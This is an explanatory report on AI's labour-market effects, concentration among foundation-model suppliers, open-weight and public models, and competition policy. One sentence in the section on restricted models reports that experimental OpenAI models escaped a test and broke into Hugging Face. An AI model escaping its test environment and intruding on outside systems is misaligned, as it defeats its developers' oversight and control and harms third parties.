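To measure AI's effect on translators, researchers would need to see the same economy without AI, and the studies use imperfect substitutes. The freelance studies use other kinds of freelance work as the comparison, but clients who save money on writing may spend it on video editing, which would make the loss look larger than it is. The payroll study compares exposed jobs with less exposed ones, which differ in education and in how they came through the pandemic. The Danish study compares chatbot users with non-users, who may also be affected. The national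 figures have no comparison group.

The studies here measure which jobs a model can do, not whose work it learned from, so none of them tests whether contributing to the training data affects who loses work. They can show that people in a trade are losing work, but not that anyone owes them for the training data.

### How work can disappear while unemployment stays at 4%

Some of these trades are small. The US has fewer than 100,000 translators and interpreters. If all of them lost their jobs and found no other work, the unemployment rate would rise by less than 0.06 percentage points.

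Slower hiring can also move people into different jobs without making them unemployed. Of every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 in ADP's sample in November 2022, about 57 were in the more exposed jobs and 43 in the rest. By June 2026, those numbers were about 51 and 47. The total had fallen by only 2, but the gap between the two groups was 19%, partly because the less exposed jobs had grown. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now manages a warehouse counts as employed in both the ADP data and the official statistics.

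Official statistics also count people as employed if they did at least one hour of paid work in the survey week. If clients now care more about price, as Siddiq and Zhang found, a freelance translator may keep her customers by charging each one less, and this would not change the unemployment rate.

New demand adds jobs elsewhere. Goldman estimates that construction work tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above its trend, more than all the layoffs that companies have blamed on AI. Few of the people laid off will get those construction jobs, since a marketer can't quickly retrain as an electrician. Unemployment can therefore stay low while particular people suffer serious losses, but low unemployment is still evidence against the claim that AI has already displaced workers on a large scale.

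### What would confirm or refute the claim

The most useful test would follow everyone who earned money from writing, translating or illustrating in 2022, including those who have since quit, and record all their income. Tax records could supply this data, and Denmark already links most of the records needed. If by 2027 these people earn much less than others who had similar incomes and education in 2022, the displacement claim holds for them. If most have made up the loss in other work, AI has changed what they do without making them poorer.

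Comparing languages could help show whether AI is the cause of translators' lost work. Models became good at French long before Lao, because the web has far more French text. If AI is taking translators' work, French translators should have lost income first, and Lao translators should lose it as models improve in Lao. Interest rates and remote work would not produce that order. If both groups lost work at the same time, AI would be a poor explanation.

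If the claim is right, the gap for young employees should appear in national data as well as ADP's, remain when comparing people with the same education, and be widest at firms that use AI most. The claim is probably wrong if the gap closes while firms use more AI, or is just as wide at firms that use none. The Danish data went against it on that last point in 2024. Repeating the survey with 2026 data would show whether that is still true now that models can do much more of the work.

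## Will capability stay in a few firms?

AI companies can keep the savings from replacing writers and illustrators only while they have no close rivals. Three companies now receive about 95% of what businesses spend on model APIs. But they keep overtaking one another, and the price of a given level of capability is falling very quickly.

### A billion dollars of training

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, which the journal Economic Policy published in 2025, divide the cost of a model into three parts. Pre-training is a large cost that the company pays once, whether it has one customer or a billion. Adapting the model to a field such as medicine is a smaller one-off cost. Running the model costs comparatively little per request. A company's average cost is therefore:

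average cost per user = training cost / number of users + running cost per user

Suppose a company spends $1 billion training a model that a better one replaces after a year, and $60 a year serving each user.

| | 1 million users | 100 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Training cost per user | $1,000 | $10 |
| Running cost per user | $60 | $60 |
| Average cost per user | $1,060 | $70 |

At a price of $100 a year, the large company makes $3 billion, while the small one has $40 million to put towards its $1 billion training bill. The small company would need 25 million users to break even, so a market of 100 million people could support four companies with 25 million users each.

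The number of firms that can survive depends on whether training costs or demand grow faster. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on compute for leading models had roughly tripled each year. If the cost of training rose to $3 billion, a company would need 75 million users, so a market of 100 million could support only one. If the market also grew to 500 million users, it could support six. The investment firm Menlo Ventures reports in *2026* (2026) that business spending on AI grew 5.4-fold in the year to September 2026. If training costs are still only tripling each year, demand is growing faster.

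A general model also has an advantage over a specialised one, because its developer can recover the cost of one training run from people who use the model for copyediting, programming or holiday planning. A company that sells only a legal model has to recover its costs from lawyers.

Low running costs can start a price war. Once companies have trained their models, each gains from any customer who pays more than $60, so rivals with similar models can keep undercutting each other until nobody recovers the billion spent on training. Economists call this Bertrand competition, and Korinek and Vipra thought the AI market was close to it in November 2024. Users preferred the top-ranked model to the fourth in only about 58% of comparisons, and OpenAI had cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92% in under 20 months. OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead when they circulated their first draft in September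 2023, but by the time they revised it, 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4.

A price war like this can end in concentration. Companies that sell near running cost need investors to pay for the next model, and if the investors lose patience, some companies will close or merge. (For their current losses, see *The case for private development under competition*.)

### Chips, staff and data

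The market for chips is much less competitive than the market for models. Korinek and Vipra cite an early 2024 estimate that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, a category that excludes the chips Google designs for itself. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and that the five largest owners together had more than 60%. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their capacity from companies among those five, some of which also compete with them.

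A customer who changes models may still depend on the same supplier for cloud computing, chips or the apps through which people reach the models, as Marciniak (2026) argues in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*. Ownership also overlaps, since Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

Researchers also prefer employers with plenty of chips, because they can run larger experiments there. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, a smaller developer, and paid Inflection $650 million for a licence. Amazon and Google made similar deals with the start-ups Adept and Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra treat these deals as effectively acquisitions.

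Latecomers may also struggle to get data, as Furendal feared. Korinek and Vipra report that 79% of American news sites had blocked OpenAI's data-collecting programs. Companies like Google also have emails, searches and videos that no newcomer can copy. But xAI, which Elon Musk founded in March 2023, had one of the three highest-ranked models within 17 months. Musk was very rich and owned a social network full of posts, so xAI's success shows only that a latecomer with such resources can catch up.

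Customers also tie themselves to a supplier through what they learn. If a firm builds a legal assistant on Anthropic's Claude, its staff find out over a year which instructions work, where the model makes mistakes and how to test it. Some of that knowledge would be useless with another model. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies this with a formal model in which a developer sets a fee and decides how much to disclose about its AI, a customer adapts the AI, and a rival developer arrives later. Disclosure helps the customer build its product but also makes switching to the rival easier.

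The developer's best strategy depends on how much the customer learns:

- If the customer learns little, the developer discloses everything and charges a high fee while it can, because the customer will leave anyway.
- If the customer learns a moderate amount, the developer keeps the high fee and discloses less, which makes leaving harder.
- If the customer learns a lot, the developer charges a low fee at first, because an experienced customer will stay and pay later.

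A law that forced companies to disclose everything could backfire in the last case. The developer could no longer expect to keep the customer, so it would charge the high fee from the start, and the customer might build less. Xu and colleagues find that this problem can disappear if customers can take their experience with them to a new supplier. Any rule that requires openness may therefore need to come with rules that make switching easier.

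### Who businesses pay

Advocates of open models often say that three companies account for 88% of business use of AI. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) cites this figure as evidence of dangerous concentration. An employee of Reflection, which develops open-weight models, wrote the article, and the figure comes from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic.

Menlo's estimate dates from the previous winter. Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) surveyed 495 AI decision-makers at American companies and asked what share of their AI work each model did. They weighted the answers by the size of each company's AI applications and checked them against public financial figures. Anthropic had 40%, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, for a total of 88%. They describe this as usage, but explain in their notes that it approximates spending on APIs. It excludes chatbot subscriptions and the AI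 features in existing office software.

The market is more concentrated in the newer figures from Menlo Ventures, with 95% of API spending going to the same three companies. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a standard measure of concentration, sums the squared market shares. On Menlo's figures, it rose from about 2,800 to about 4,100 in a year. American merger guidelines count any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

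Other surveys rank the companies differently. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) found OpenAI well ahead in January. The survey came from a16z, which has invested in OpenAI, so each investment firm found a company it had invested in to be in the lead. The samples may explain much of the difference, since the a16z survey covered 100 very large companies and excluded the coding start-ups that buy heavily from Anthropic. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) uses payment records from Ramp, which sells company cards, instead of a survey.

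| Source | What it measures | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tully and colleagues, November 2025 | Share of API spending | 40% | 27% | 21% |
| Wang and colleagues, January 2026 | Share of spending on models | – | 56% | – |
| Menlo Ventures, November 2026 | Share of API spending | 55% | 31% | 9% |
| Kharazian, October 2026 | Share of businesses that pay the company | 44.8% | 40.6% | – |

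The leaders have changed quickly. Tully and colleagues put OpenAI's share at 50% in 2023 and Anthropic's at 12%. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reported that Anthropic did not pass OpenAI on Ramp's measure until April 2026. Google's fall from 21% to 9% is the most surprising change, because Google has the most computing capacity, a huge number of users and its own office software, advantages that should let one firm take over. Google may be doing better in products outside API spending, but it has not been able to turn its size into sales to software developers.

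Many businesses also buy from more than one supplier. Kharazian's *Anthropic's breakout month* reports that 16% of businesses were paying both OpenAI and Anthropic, up from 8% a year earlier. In the October data, 56.8% of businesses paid for AI, and the shares paying OpenAI and Anthropic add up to 85.4%, so at least 28.6% of businesses, or about half of those paying for AI, must have paid both. Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI* found that 36% of the largest companies, and 49% of somewhat smaller ones, might replace a main AI platform within a year.

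Just 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from Ramp's customers. Most of these businesses are technology and finance companies with their own engineers, so they can probably switch suppliers more easily than a small shop can, and market shares could change within months if they did. Ordinary companies are more cautious. In the a16z survey, 65% preferred to buy AI from an established software supplier when they could, and Microsoft led in AI applications although most of its AI ran on other companies' models.

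### When a supplier gains by slowing a customer down

The maker of Cursor, a programming tool, buys access to Claude from Anthropic, which sells a competing tool, Claude Code. Anthropic could give Cursor slower replies, tighter limits or later access to new features. Economists call this foreclosure, and *The Inference Bottleneck* works out when it would be profitable.

Suppose a supplier earns $4 a month through its API from each of a rival app's 1,000 customers, and $10 a month from each customer of its own app. If it slows the rival's service and 200 customers leave, it loses $800 a month. The sabotage makes money if 100 of them move to the supplier's app, which brings in $1,000 a month, but not if only 60 do, which brings in $600. The supplier would lose another $3,200 a month if the rival noticed and moved its remaining 800 customers to a different supplier.

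The paper's formula for the difference in quality between the supplier's own service and its rivals' is:

gap = (1/γ) × { α m S [(1 − S) + s] − p ρ η / q }

Here α is how much an app's quality depends on the AI model, and m is the profit margin on the supplier's own app. S is that app's market share, and s is the share of each rival. The part after the minus sign is the API income at risk. It rises with the API price p, the chance ρ that a rival uses the supplier at all, and η, which measures how readily rivals leave when service gets worse. It falls as the quality q that rivals receive rises. γ is the cost of providing good service. The gap can grow because the supplier improves its own service or because it worsens its rivals', and a regulator would struggle to tell which.

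On this reasoning, foreclosure is most tempting for a company with profitable apps and customers who can't easily leave. The paper ranks Google highest, with a gap of 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, and OpenAI next with 0.20. Both scores are higher than the paper's formula allows. With its own values for Google (α = 0.8, m = 0.4 and γ = 1), the gap can't exceed 0.16 whatever the market shares, and the limit for OpenAI is about 0.19. The paper calls its scores illustrative. The better reason for putting Google first is that it owns a search engine, a browser, a phone operating system and office software that it could favour.

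Anthropic had little to gain from favouring its consumer chatbot in April 2026, because about 80% of its revenue came from businesses and API customers. In programming, Menlo Ventures estimates that sales of the AI companies' own coding agents grew from $1 billion to $24 billion within a year, while sales of all other coding tools grew 2.9-fold to $10 billion. With 70% of this market, the AI companies have more to gain from hurting the rival tools they supply. But those rivals are probably not suffering much sabotage yet, since their sales nearly tripled.

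Foreclosure could also come later, if a supplier treats everyone equally while businesses are choosing a model, then cuts quality once they have built products around it. In spring 2026 developers complained that Claude Opus 4.6 had got worse, and Anthropic denied that it had deliberately moved computing power elsewhere. From outside, a chip shortage would look much the same as deliberate degradation. An auditor could investigate by sending identical requests simultaneously through the supplier's own app and its API for several months, and comparing speed, errors and limits.

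### Falling prices and fast followers

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents a question.

*The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, shows a much slower fall. The price of the cheapest model about as good as GPT-4 fell roughly 60-fold in 45 months, or about three-fold a year. Mozilla tracked the price per token of one fairly old level of ability, while Epoch AI measured the cost of getting the answers, which also falls when a model needs fewer tokens.

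Kharazian found that the average price businesses paid per token fell by 21% in a single month this autumn. If that rate held for a year, tokens would become about 17 times cheaper. But the average also falls when customers switch to cheaper models, and one month is too short to establish a trend.

Falling prices are weaker evidence of competition than they seem, because a monopolist whose costs fell would usually cut its prices too, to sell more. It would be more useful to know whether profit margins are shrinking. Prices can also rise again. In August 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek raised its output price by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, the first increase Mozilla recorded for an open model. Customers could switch to another host of the same model, which they can't do with a closed model.

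Followers spend less than leaders partly because they can train their models on the leaders' answers, a method called distillation. In 2023 researchers at Stanford University used an OpenAI model to write 52,000 instructions with good answers, then trained a small Meta model on them. The project cost less than $600, and the resulting model, Alpaca, behaved much like OpenAI's on simple requests. But Alpaca copied the style of the answers more easily than the ability behind them, and the researchers still needed Meta's model as a starting point.

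Leading companies forbid customers from training competing models on their models' outputs, a practice called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If distillation explains much of the followers' progress, they may stay close behind the leaders without ever passing them. The leaders could increase their lead by letting fewer people use their best models.

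### How far behind open-weight models are

On 1 September 2026, the four highest-ranked models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, were closed and the next four were open. Mozilla reports that the best open model was three points behind the leader and cost 60% as much. On Epoch AI's index, open models are about four months behind on average.

Mozilla's other estimate uses the length of tasks that models can finish. The evaluator METR measures a task's length by how long it takes skilled people, then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. The best closed models could manage tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones. The closed models' task length was doubling every 5.5 months, so the open models were about 0.8 of a doubling, or 4.4 months, behind.

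The open models' task length was doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, the open models would catch up in about 11 months. But this projection is risky because it is easier to improve quickly when someone else has already shown what works.

The three-point difference also doesn't reflect how much hardware the best open models need. The best model that runs on one server was ten points behind the leader, and the best that runs on a single graphics chip was 23 points behind. A university or small business that wants to run its own model may therefore be much more than three points behind.

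The gap also varies by task. Moonshot's K3, the best open model in Mozilla's comparison, scored 88.3 on a test of computer-terminal work, against 88.8 for the top closed model. On professional knowledge work, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led K3 by 92 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 63% of comparisons. In a test that required finding several facts in a very long document, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek's best model 41%. The developers ran most of the task tests themselves, so they may have chosen ones that suited their models.

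Customers seem to value the lead of closed models highly. Menlo Ventures estimates that open models account for 19% of business usage but only 4% of spending. If both figures cover the same customers, businesses pay more than five times as much per unit of usage for closed models. A four-month lead may be worth a lot to a software company that wants the fewest mistakes, but very little to a shop that needs product descriptions.

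Open models also depend on fairly few developers. In August 2026 they made up eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models, and Chinese companies had built seven of the eight. If those companies stopped publishing weights, the gap would start to widen with the next closed release. (Whether publicly funded models could replace them is a question for *Can shared models be good enough, used and safe?*)

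### Models that most people cannot use

These comparisons cover only models that anyone can buy. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new Claude Mythos Preview to about a dozen partners for finding weaknesses in important software, and kept it from about 95% of its paying customers. *The Inference Bottleneck* estimates that the best model on general sale was 25% to 40% less capable than Mythos Preview on cybersecurity tests. Comparing open models with those on sale that month would have understated Anthropic's lead.

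In June Anthropic began selling Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. So this restriction lasted about two months for most uses. OpenAI also had experimental models that customers could not buy, including the ones that escaped a test in July and broke into the AI-sharing site Hugging Face.

Suppose a company uses its best model internally for three months before selling it. If open models are 4.4 months behind the models on sale, they are 7.4 months behind the company's best. If the length of the tasks models can finish doubles every 5.5 months, the company's best model could finish tasks about 2.5 times as long as open models can, compared with 1.74 times for the models on sale. The head start would matter more if the company's researchers used the model to build its successor faster.

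Secrecy is expensive, though. The company in the earlier example collected $4 billion a year above its running costs, so delaying a release by three months could cost it up to $1 billion, as much as it spent on training. The loss would be smaller if customers kept paying for the older model. Companies with close rivals have a strong reason to release, while a company with a long lead could afford to wait.

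A company may also hold a model back because it is dangerous, because chips are scarce or because rivals would copy its answers. Outsiders can't easily tell which reason applies. *The Inference Bottleneck* proposes that a company should have to publish its reason, give access to every organisation with a comparable need and state the conditions for a wider release. According to the paper, Anthropic met these requirements with Mythos Preview, and its partners included two competitors, Google and Microsoft.

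Some developers have also become less open. Meta published the weights of its Llama models, but Xu and colleagues note that in April 2026 it offered its new Muse Spark model only through its own apps and an API. OpenAI became more open in 2025, when it released its open-weight gpt-oss models, but it kept its best models closed.

### What competition authorities have done

In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission published a study of the deals that tied OpenAI to Microsoft, and Anthropic to Amazon and Google. The cloud companies had received shares of revenue and rights to be consulted, and the AI companies had to spend much of the investment on their partners' cloud services. The Commission's staff did not accuse anyone of breaking the law, but they warned that these terms could make it harder for the AI companies to change cloud provider and could give the investors sensitive information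 about a competitor.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in March 2025 that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft influenced OpenAI but did not control it.

Authorities have been tougher on companies that might use an older monopoly to promote their AI. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta, who had ruled that Google illegally monopolised search, banned it from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine, browser or Gemini app. He also ordered Google to share some search data with rivals. But he refused to make it sell its browser, and wrote that generative AI had changed the course of the case. In October the British authority gained the power to set special rules for Google's search business, including AI Overviews but not the separate Gemini assistant.

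The clearest case so far of a company shutting out AI rivals is Meta's change to WhatsApp's terms in late 2025, which barred other companies' general-purpose chatbots from the app while Meta offered its own there. In December, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the new terms, and the European Commission opened an investigation. In February 2026 the Commission told Meta that it intended to order the company to let rivals back in while the case continued. Meta could shut rivals out because it controlled access to WhatsApp's users, and such control can matter as much as having the best model.

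None of these decisions found a monopoly in foundation models themselves, and authorities may find it hard to prove one while the leading firms keep changing places.

### Signs that the market is tipping

A market tips when the leader's advantages reinforce each other until its rivals give up. For example, more customers bring in more money for training, which leads to a better model, which brings in more customers. The table lists measures that would show this happening.

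| Measure | Latest figure | What would suggest tipping |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined share of API spending | 86%, up from 67% a year earlier | One of them keeps most of it for several years |
| Businesses that pay both companies | At least 29%, up from 16% last winter | The figure falls while more businesses buy AI |
| Gap between open and closed models | About four months | It grows over several rounds of releases |
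| Delay before the public can buy the best model | About two months for Mythos Preview | Delays get longer and companies stop explaining them |
| Coding tools sold by other companies | $10 billion of a $34 billion market | Their sales fall while their API service gets worse |
| Cost of a fixed level of ability | Falling about 13-fold a year | It stops falling while chips keep getting cheaper |

Only the first measure currently points towards tipping, and market share alone is a poor guide. OpenAI had half of business API spending in 2023 and looked hard to catch, but two years later it had 27%. Anthropic's 55% could shrink as quickly if its largest customers found a better coding model.

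The resources of new entrants may give an earlier warning that capability will stay in a few firms. SpaceXAI, which now develops Musk's Grok models, counted 6.3% of Ramp's businesses as customers in October, up from 4.1% a month before, and Kharazian expects it to force OpenAI and Anthropic to lower their prices. Like xAI in 2023, it has a lot of money and computing power. If only firms with such resources can enter, the market may keep three or four competing suppliers but remain closed to everyone else.

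## Can shared models be good enough, used and safe?

Public institutions have entered the market with far less money than SpaceXAI. In September 2025, two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released Apertus, a fully open model. Version 1.5 followed in July 2026. Apertus is the best evidence on whether a public model can be worth using, because its makers have published more about it than almost any other developer has about its own models.

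### How Switzerland built a model

Apertus comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. The team first trained both on 15 trillion tokens of text using Alps, a public supercomputer. For version 1.5, they trained the small model on another 4 trillion tokens and the large one on another 2 trillion (Xu, Turki and colleagues, *Apertus 1.5*, 2026). The new data included images and sound, so the models can read a chart or listen to a recording, though they answer only in text. They can also take in 262,144 tokens at once, four times as many as before.

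The team used only publicly available data and left out material with restrictive licences. If a website's owner had told AI companies' crawlers to stay away, the team also removed copies made before the owner objected. *Apertus* (2026), the report on the first version, also describes how the team limited memorising by not scoring the model on some words of each passage during training. The model was therefore not trained to predict those words, and it rarely recites a passage in full. This addresses the Munich court's concern in the song lyrics case.

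Even this team finds full disclosure hard to keep up. AIAL, a research laboratory in Dublin, grades the training-data summaries that EU law requires. Version 1.0 scored 93% for transparency, the highest mark at the time, but AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* gives the new version 54%. AIAL's main complaint is that the new summary mentions programs that copied web pages but doesn't explain how the team used those programs.

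Xu and colleagues report a training speed of nearly 5,500 tokens a second per chip. At that speed, training the small model on its first 15 trillion tokens would take about 760,000 chip-hours. The large model has nearly nine times as many weights, so training it on the same text would take about 6.7 million chip-hours. Version 1.5 adds about 1.1 million. At $2 per chip-hour, the total would be roughly $17 million, excluding salaries, experiments, failed runs and post-training. OpenAI spent about $34 billion in 2025, or about $17 million every four and a half hours.

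The team also has to share its supercomputer, Alps, with other scientists. Downloading images from thousands of websites risked getting Alps blocked by some of them, which would have cut off unrelated research projects too.

### How good it is

Apertus 1.5 does well against models built under similar rules. Xu and colleagues report that the small version outperforms fully open models of its size on knowledge, instruction following and questions about different cultures. It also follows instructions better than every open-weight model they compared it with. Letting the small model reason before answering raised its mathematics scores by up to 20 points.

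Apertus does much worse against the best models. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that fully open models still trail open-weight ones, which trail the leading closed ones. Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* quotes an estimate by Artificialy that version 1.0 was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. Artificialy is a Swiss company that uses Apertus for its clients, so it has no obvious reason to understate the model's quality.

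A two-year lag makes a public model much less able to restrain private prices. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of ability falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, private companies can offer the same ability after two years for about 1/169 of its original cost, so the public model mostly competes with private models that are already very cheap.

Apertus is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies", said Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, in the release announcement from CSCS (2026). He wants organisations to have a transparent model they can build on.

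### Who uses it

Apertus had passed 4 million downloads after a year, according to Swissinfo, but download counts are a poor measure of use. Oleg Lavrovsky, who manages the project's community, knows of at least 70 organisations or projects running the model and more than 100 adapted versions.

The canton of Ticino has chosen Apertus to translate administrative documents. Its migration office handles personal papers in many languages and can now translate them without sending them to a commercial provider. About 40% of the model's training text is in languages other than English. Bajour, a news site in Basel, runs the model in its own newsroom to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have contradicted themselves.

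These users chose Apertus because they could run it themselves and knew what data it was trained on. Scores matter less to them than to a programmer choosing a coding tool. But 70 known uses in a year is few, and Liip, a Swiss digital agency that has tested Apertus thoroughly, had not yet used it in a client project.

The Apertus team also sees little of how people use the model, a problem Tan and colleagues described for open models. Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) reports that Proton, the Swiss company known for encrypted email, will pass on to the team feedback that users of its AI assistant volunteer. This is a sensible way around the problem, though people who volunteer feedback may not be typical users.

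### A test on Zurich's city chatbot

Liip runs a chatbot that answers questions about Zurich from the city's official web pages. The main version uses an OpenAI model and an alternative version uses Apertus, so Liip could compare them. Liip's *Apertus 1.5* gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in a family that OpenAI released the same month as Apertus 1.5. Software scored each answer from 1 to 6.

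| Measure | Apertus 1.0 | Apertus 1.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users' questions with a good answer (above 3) | 40% | 59% | 87% |
| Real users' questions with an acceptable answer (above 2) | 92% | 87% | 99% |
| How closely answers keep to the city's pages (0 to 1) | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| Average score on 20 identical questions | 4.40 | 4.70 | 5.15 |

Apertus 1.5 gives more good answers than version 1.0 but fewer acceptable ones, because it refuses more often when it can't find the answer. When asked who the mayor was, version 1.0 named the previous mayor, while version 1.5 replied that the documents did not contain the name. A refusal is more useful than a wrong name, even though it gets a lower score.

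On the 20 identical questions, Luna won six, Apertus won two and they tied on the rest. Luna led by an average of 0.45 points, but the lead would be 0.74 without one question, where Luna got the lowest possible score when asked in German who it was. Liip itself says this is not a scientific benchmark.

The comparison also puts Apertus at a disadvantage. Its version of the chatbot uses different software to find relevant pages, and that software sometimes picked ten-year-old statistics over current ones. Apertus tokens cost about four times as much, so Liip gives Apertus half as much text from the city's website for each question, 16,000 tokens instead of 32,000. That text still costs about twice as much per question. Public developers may therefore need to work on cheaper inference and better search software as much as on the model.

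### A local chatbot for Portugal's public services

In *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable*, Branco, Gomes and colleagues (2026) at the University of Lisbon ran a similar test on a national service. Portugal's government website has a chatbot, supplied by a large technology company, that helps people with more than 2,300 public services, from passports to pensions. The researchers built a competitor that runs on their own machines. It uses Gervásio, a version of Meta's Llama with extra training in European Portuguese, and looks up each answer in the government's web pages.

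They wrote 146 questions, each in a short and a wordier version, making 292 in all. Most had an answer on the website, and the rest, such as how to claim a refund for a Tarot reading, were meant to catch the chatbots out. Another model then rated how closely each reply matched the correct answer, from 0 to 5. They also asked each system 61 questions that a government chatbot should not answer, such as a request for a dirty joke.

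| System | Short questions | Wordy questions | Unsuitable questions left unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local chatbot, 70 billion weights | 4.14 | 3.97 | 98% |
| Government's commercial chatbot | 4.02 | 4.01 | 100% |
| Same local model without the web pages | 3.53 | 3.55 | 87% |
| Local chatbot, 8 billion weights | 2.84 | 2.70 | 97% |

The local chatbot matched the commercial one, and much of its score came from the web pages. Without them, the same model scores about 0.6 points lower on short questions, a drop five times as large as the local chatbot's lead over the commercial one. For a job like this, a city or ministry with good documents and a way to search them does not need the best model.

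The scoring may have favoured the local system, because Llama 3.3 marked the answers and Gervásio is built on Llama 3.3, so it may give higher scores to Gervásio's phrasing. The local chatbot also wrongly treated about 6% of valid questions as outside its area, which lowered its average because those answers scored 0.

Branco and colleagues conclude that governments can comfortably afford such a service, but they give no price. They ran it on ten Nvidia chips. With 100 simultaneous users, half waited up to 23 seconds for 100 tokens, or about 75 words. With 500, half waited up to a minute. If the machine costs $150,000, lasts three years and answers 5,000 questions a day, the hardware would cost about 3 cents a question. Two engineers earning $100,000 a year each would add about 11 cents. A small town with 50 questions a day could not justify hiring them, but many towns could share one service.

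### Good enough for what?

Advocates of public models use "good enough" to mean at least three things. A model may be good enough to replace the best private ones, to hold down their prices, or to do a particular job. Nobody has shown that a public model can replace the best private ones. Whether one can hold down prices depends on how much buyers lose by switching, as *The case for publicly built models* explains. Whether a model can do a particular job is the easiest to test, and the Portuguese chatbot passes that test.

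The cost of mistakes often matters more than the price of the model. In Liip's data, Luna gave a good answer to about 27 more users in every 100 than Apertus. Suppose one in five of those 27 then phones the city, and each call costs $5 to handle. With Apertus, the extra calls would cost the city about $27,000 per 100,000 questions, probably more than the tokens would. The city would have to decide whether controlling its own system was worth that much.

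For Ticino's migration office, the alternative to Apertus may be a human translator or an older program, because the office doesn't want a commercial provider to see the papers. So a model somewhat worse than Luna could still be the best one the office can use. But a programmer with no secrets to protect has little reason to accept a model two years out of date.

A public model could also serve as insurance in case companies stop publishing good weights. It could do this even if few people use it now, but a government would have to keep paying for something that looks unnecessary in most years.

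### Other public projects

OpenEuroLLM, the group of 20 European institutions, released Prelude 9B in December 2026 with its weights, code and training logs. It is a base model, so it continues a piece of text but has not learned to answer questions or follow instructions. Researchers can study it and companies can train it further, but there is no chat version for the public yet. The group's 10 million chip-hours, slightly more than the Apertus estimate above, should be enough for a model of about Apertus's quality in European languages.

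Singapore took a cheaper route. Its SEA-LION project adapts other developers' models to Southeast Asian languages, and Swissinfo reports that one version is now built on Apertus. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, the public programme behind SEA-LION, said they chose Apertus partly because researchers need to know exactly what data a model learned from. He also thinks truly open models perform worse because their developers can't use some data. By sharing the early stages of training, Switzerland and Singapore avoid paying twice for the most expensive part. Supporters of an Airbus for AI want to do the same on a larger scale.

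Most people can't run any of these models at home. The Public AI Inference Utility, a non-profit that opened in September 2025, lets them use several through a website, and software developers can connect their own programs to it. The utility is the official international host of Apertus, and Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) announced that people could try the small version without an account. Its listed partners include public computing centres in Germany and Australia, but also Amazon's cloud business and Intel, so it gets some of its computing from the large technology companies it is meant to reduce dependence on.

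Current AI, a non-profit, has more money than any of these projects but has produced less so far. It began at a summit in Paris in early 2025 with 100 million euros from the French government. Stanciuc (2026), in *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI*, reports that commitments had passed $400 million by July 2026, that the group hopes to raise $2.5 billion over five years, and that it had only just started spending. Its other backers include the Ford and MacArthur foundations, Salesforce and Google DeepMind. Ayah Bdeir, its chief executive, stresses that they are funders who expect no return. DeepMind still has an interest in what a public rival to Google's models looks like, so the group's independence will depend on who decides how to spend the money.

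### What governments are paying for

Sitaraman and Parek (2025), in *The Global Rise of Public AI*, surveyed nine governments and found four ways of providing public AI. Many governments combine several of them. The survey covered only government-backed projects, so it excluded non-profits' open models such as OLMo.

| Approach | Example | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy AI from companies, or accept donations | The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) | Quick to start | May strengthen the dominant companies |
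| Fund universities and non-profits | Empire AI in New York | Builds on existing researchers | Hard to match private companies' scale |
| Work through companies the state owns or influences | China | Direct influence over the industry | Little separation between the state and business |
| Run a public service beside private ones | An AI public option | The government learns how to do the work | Slow to set up |

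Apertus fits the second approach best. It is not quite a public option, because no government has promised everyone a reliable service at a known price.

American plans have been much larger than the programmes that followed. In 2023 a federal task force recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years on NAIRR, to give researchers access to computers and data. By 2025 the pilot relied mainly on donations, including computing power from Amazon's cloud business and access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies can withdraw their donations, and researchers who learn to use the donated tools may become paying customers.

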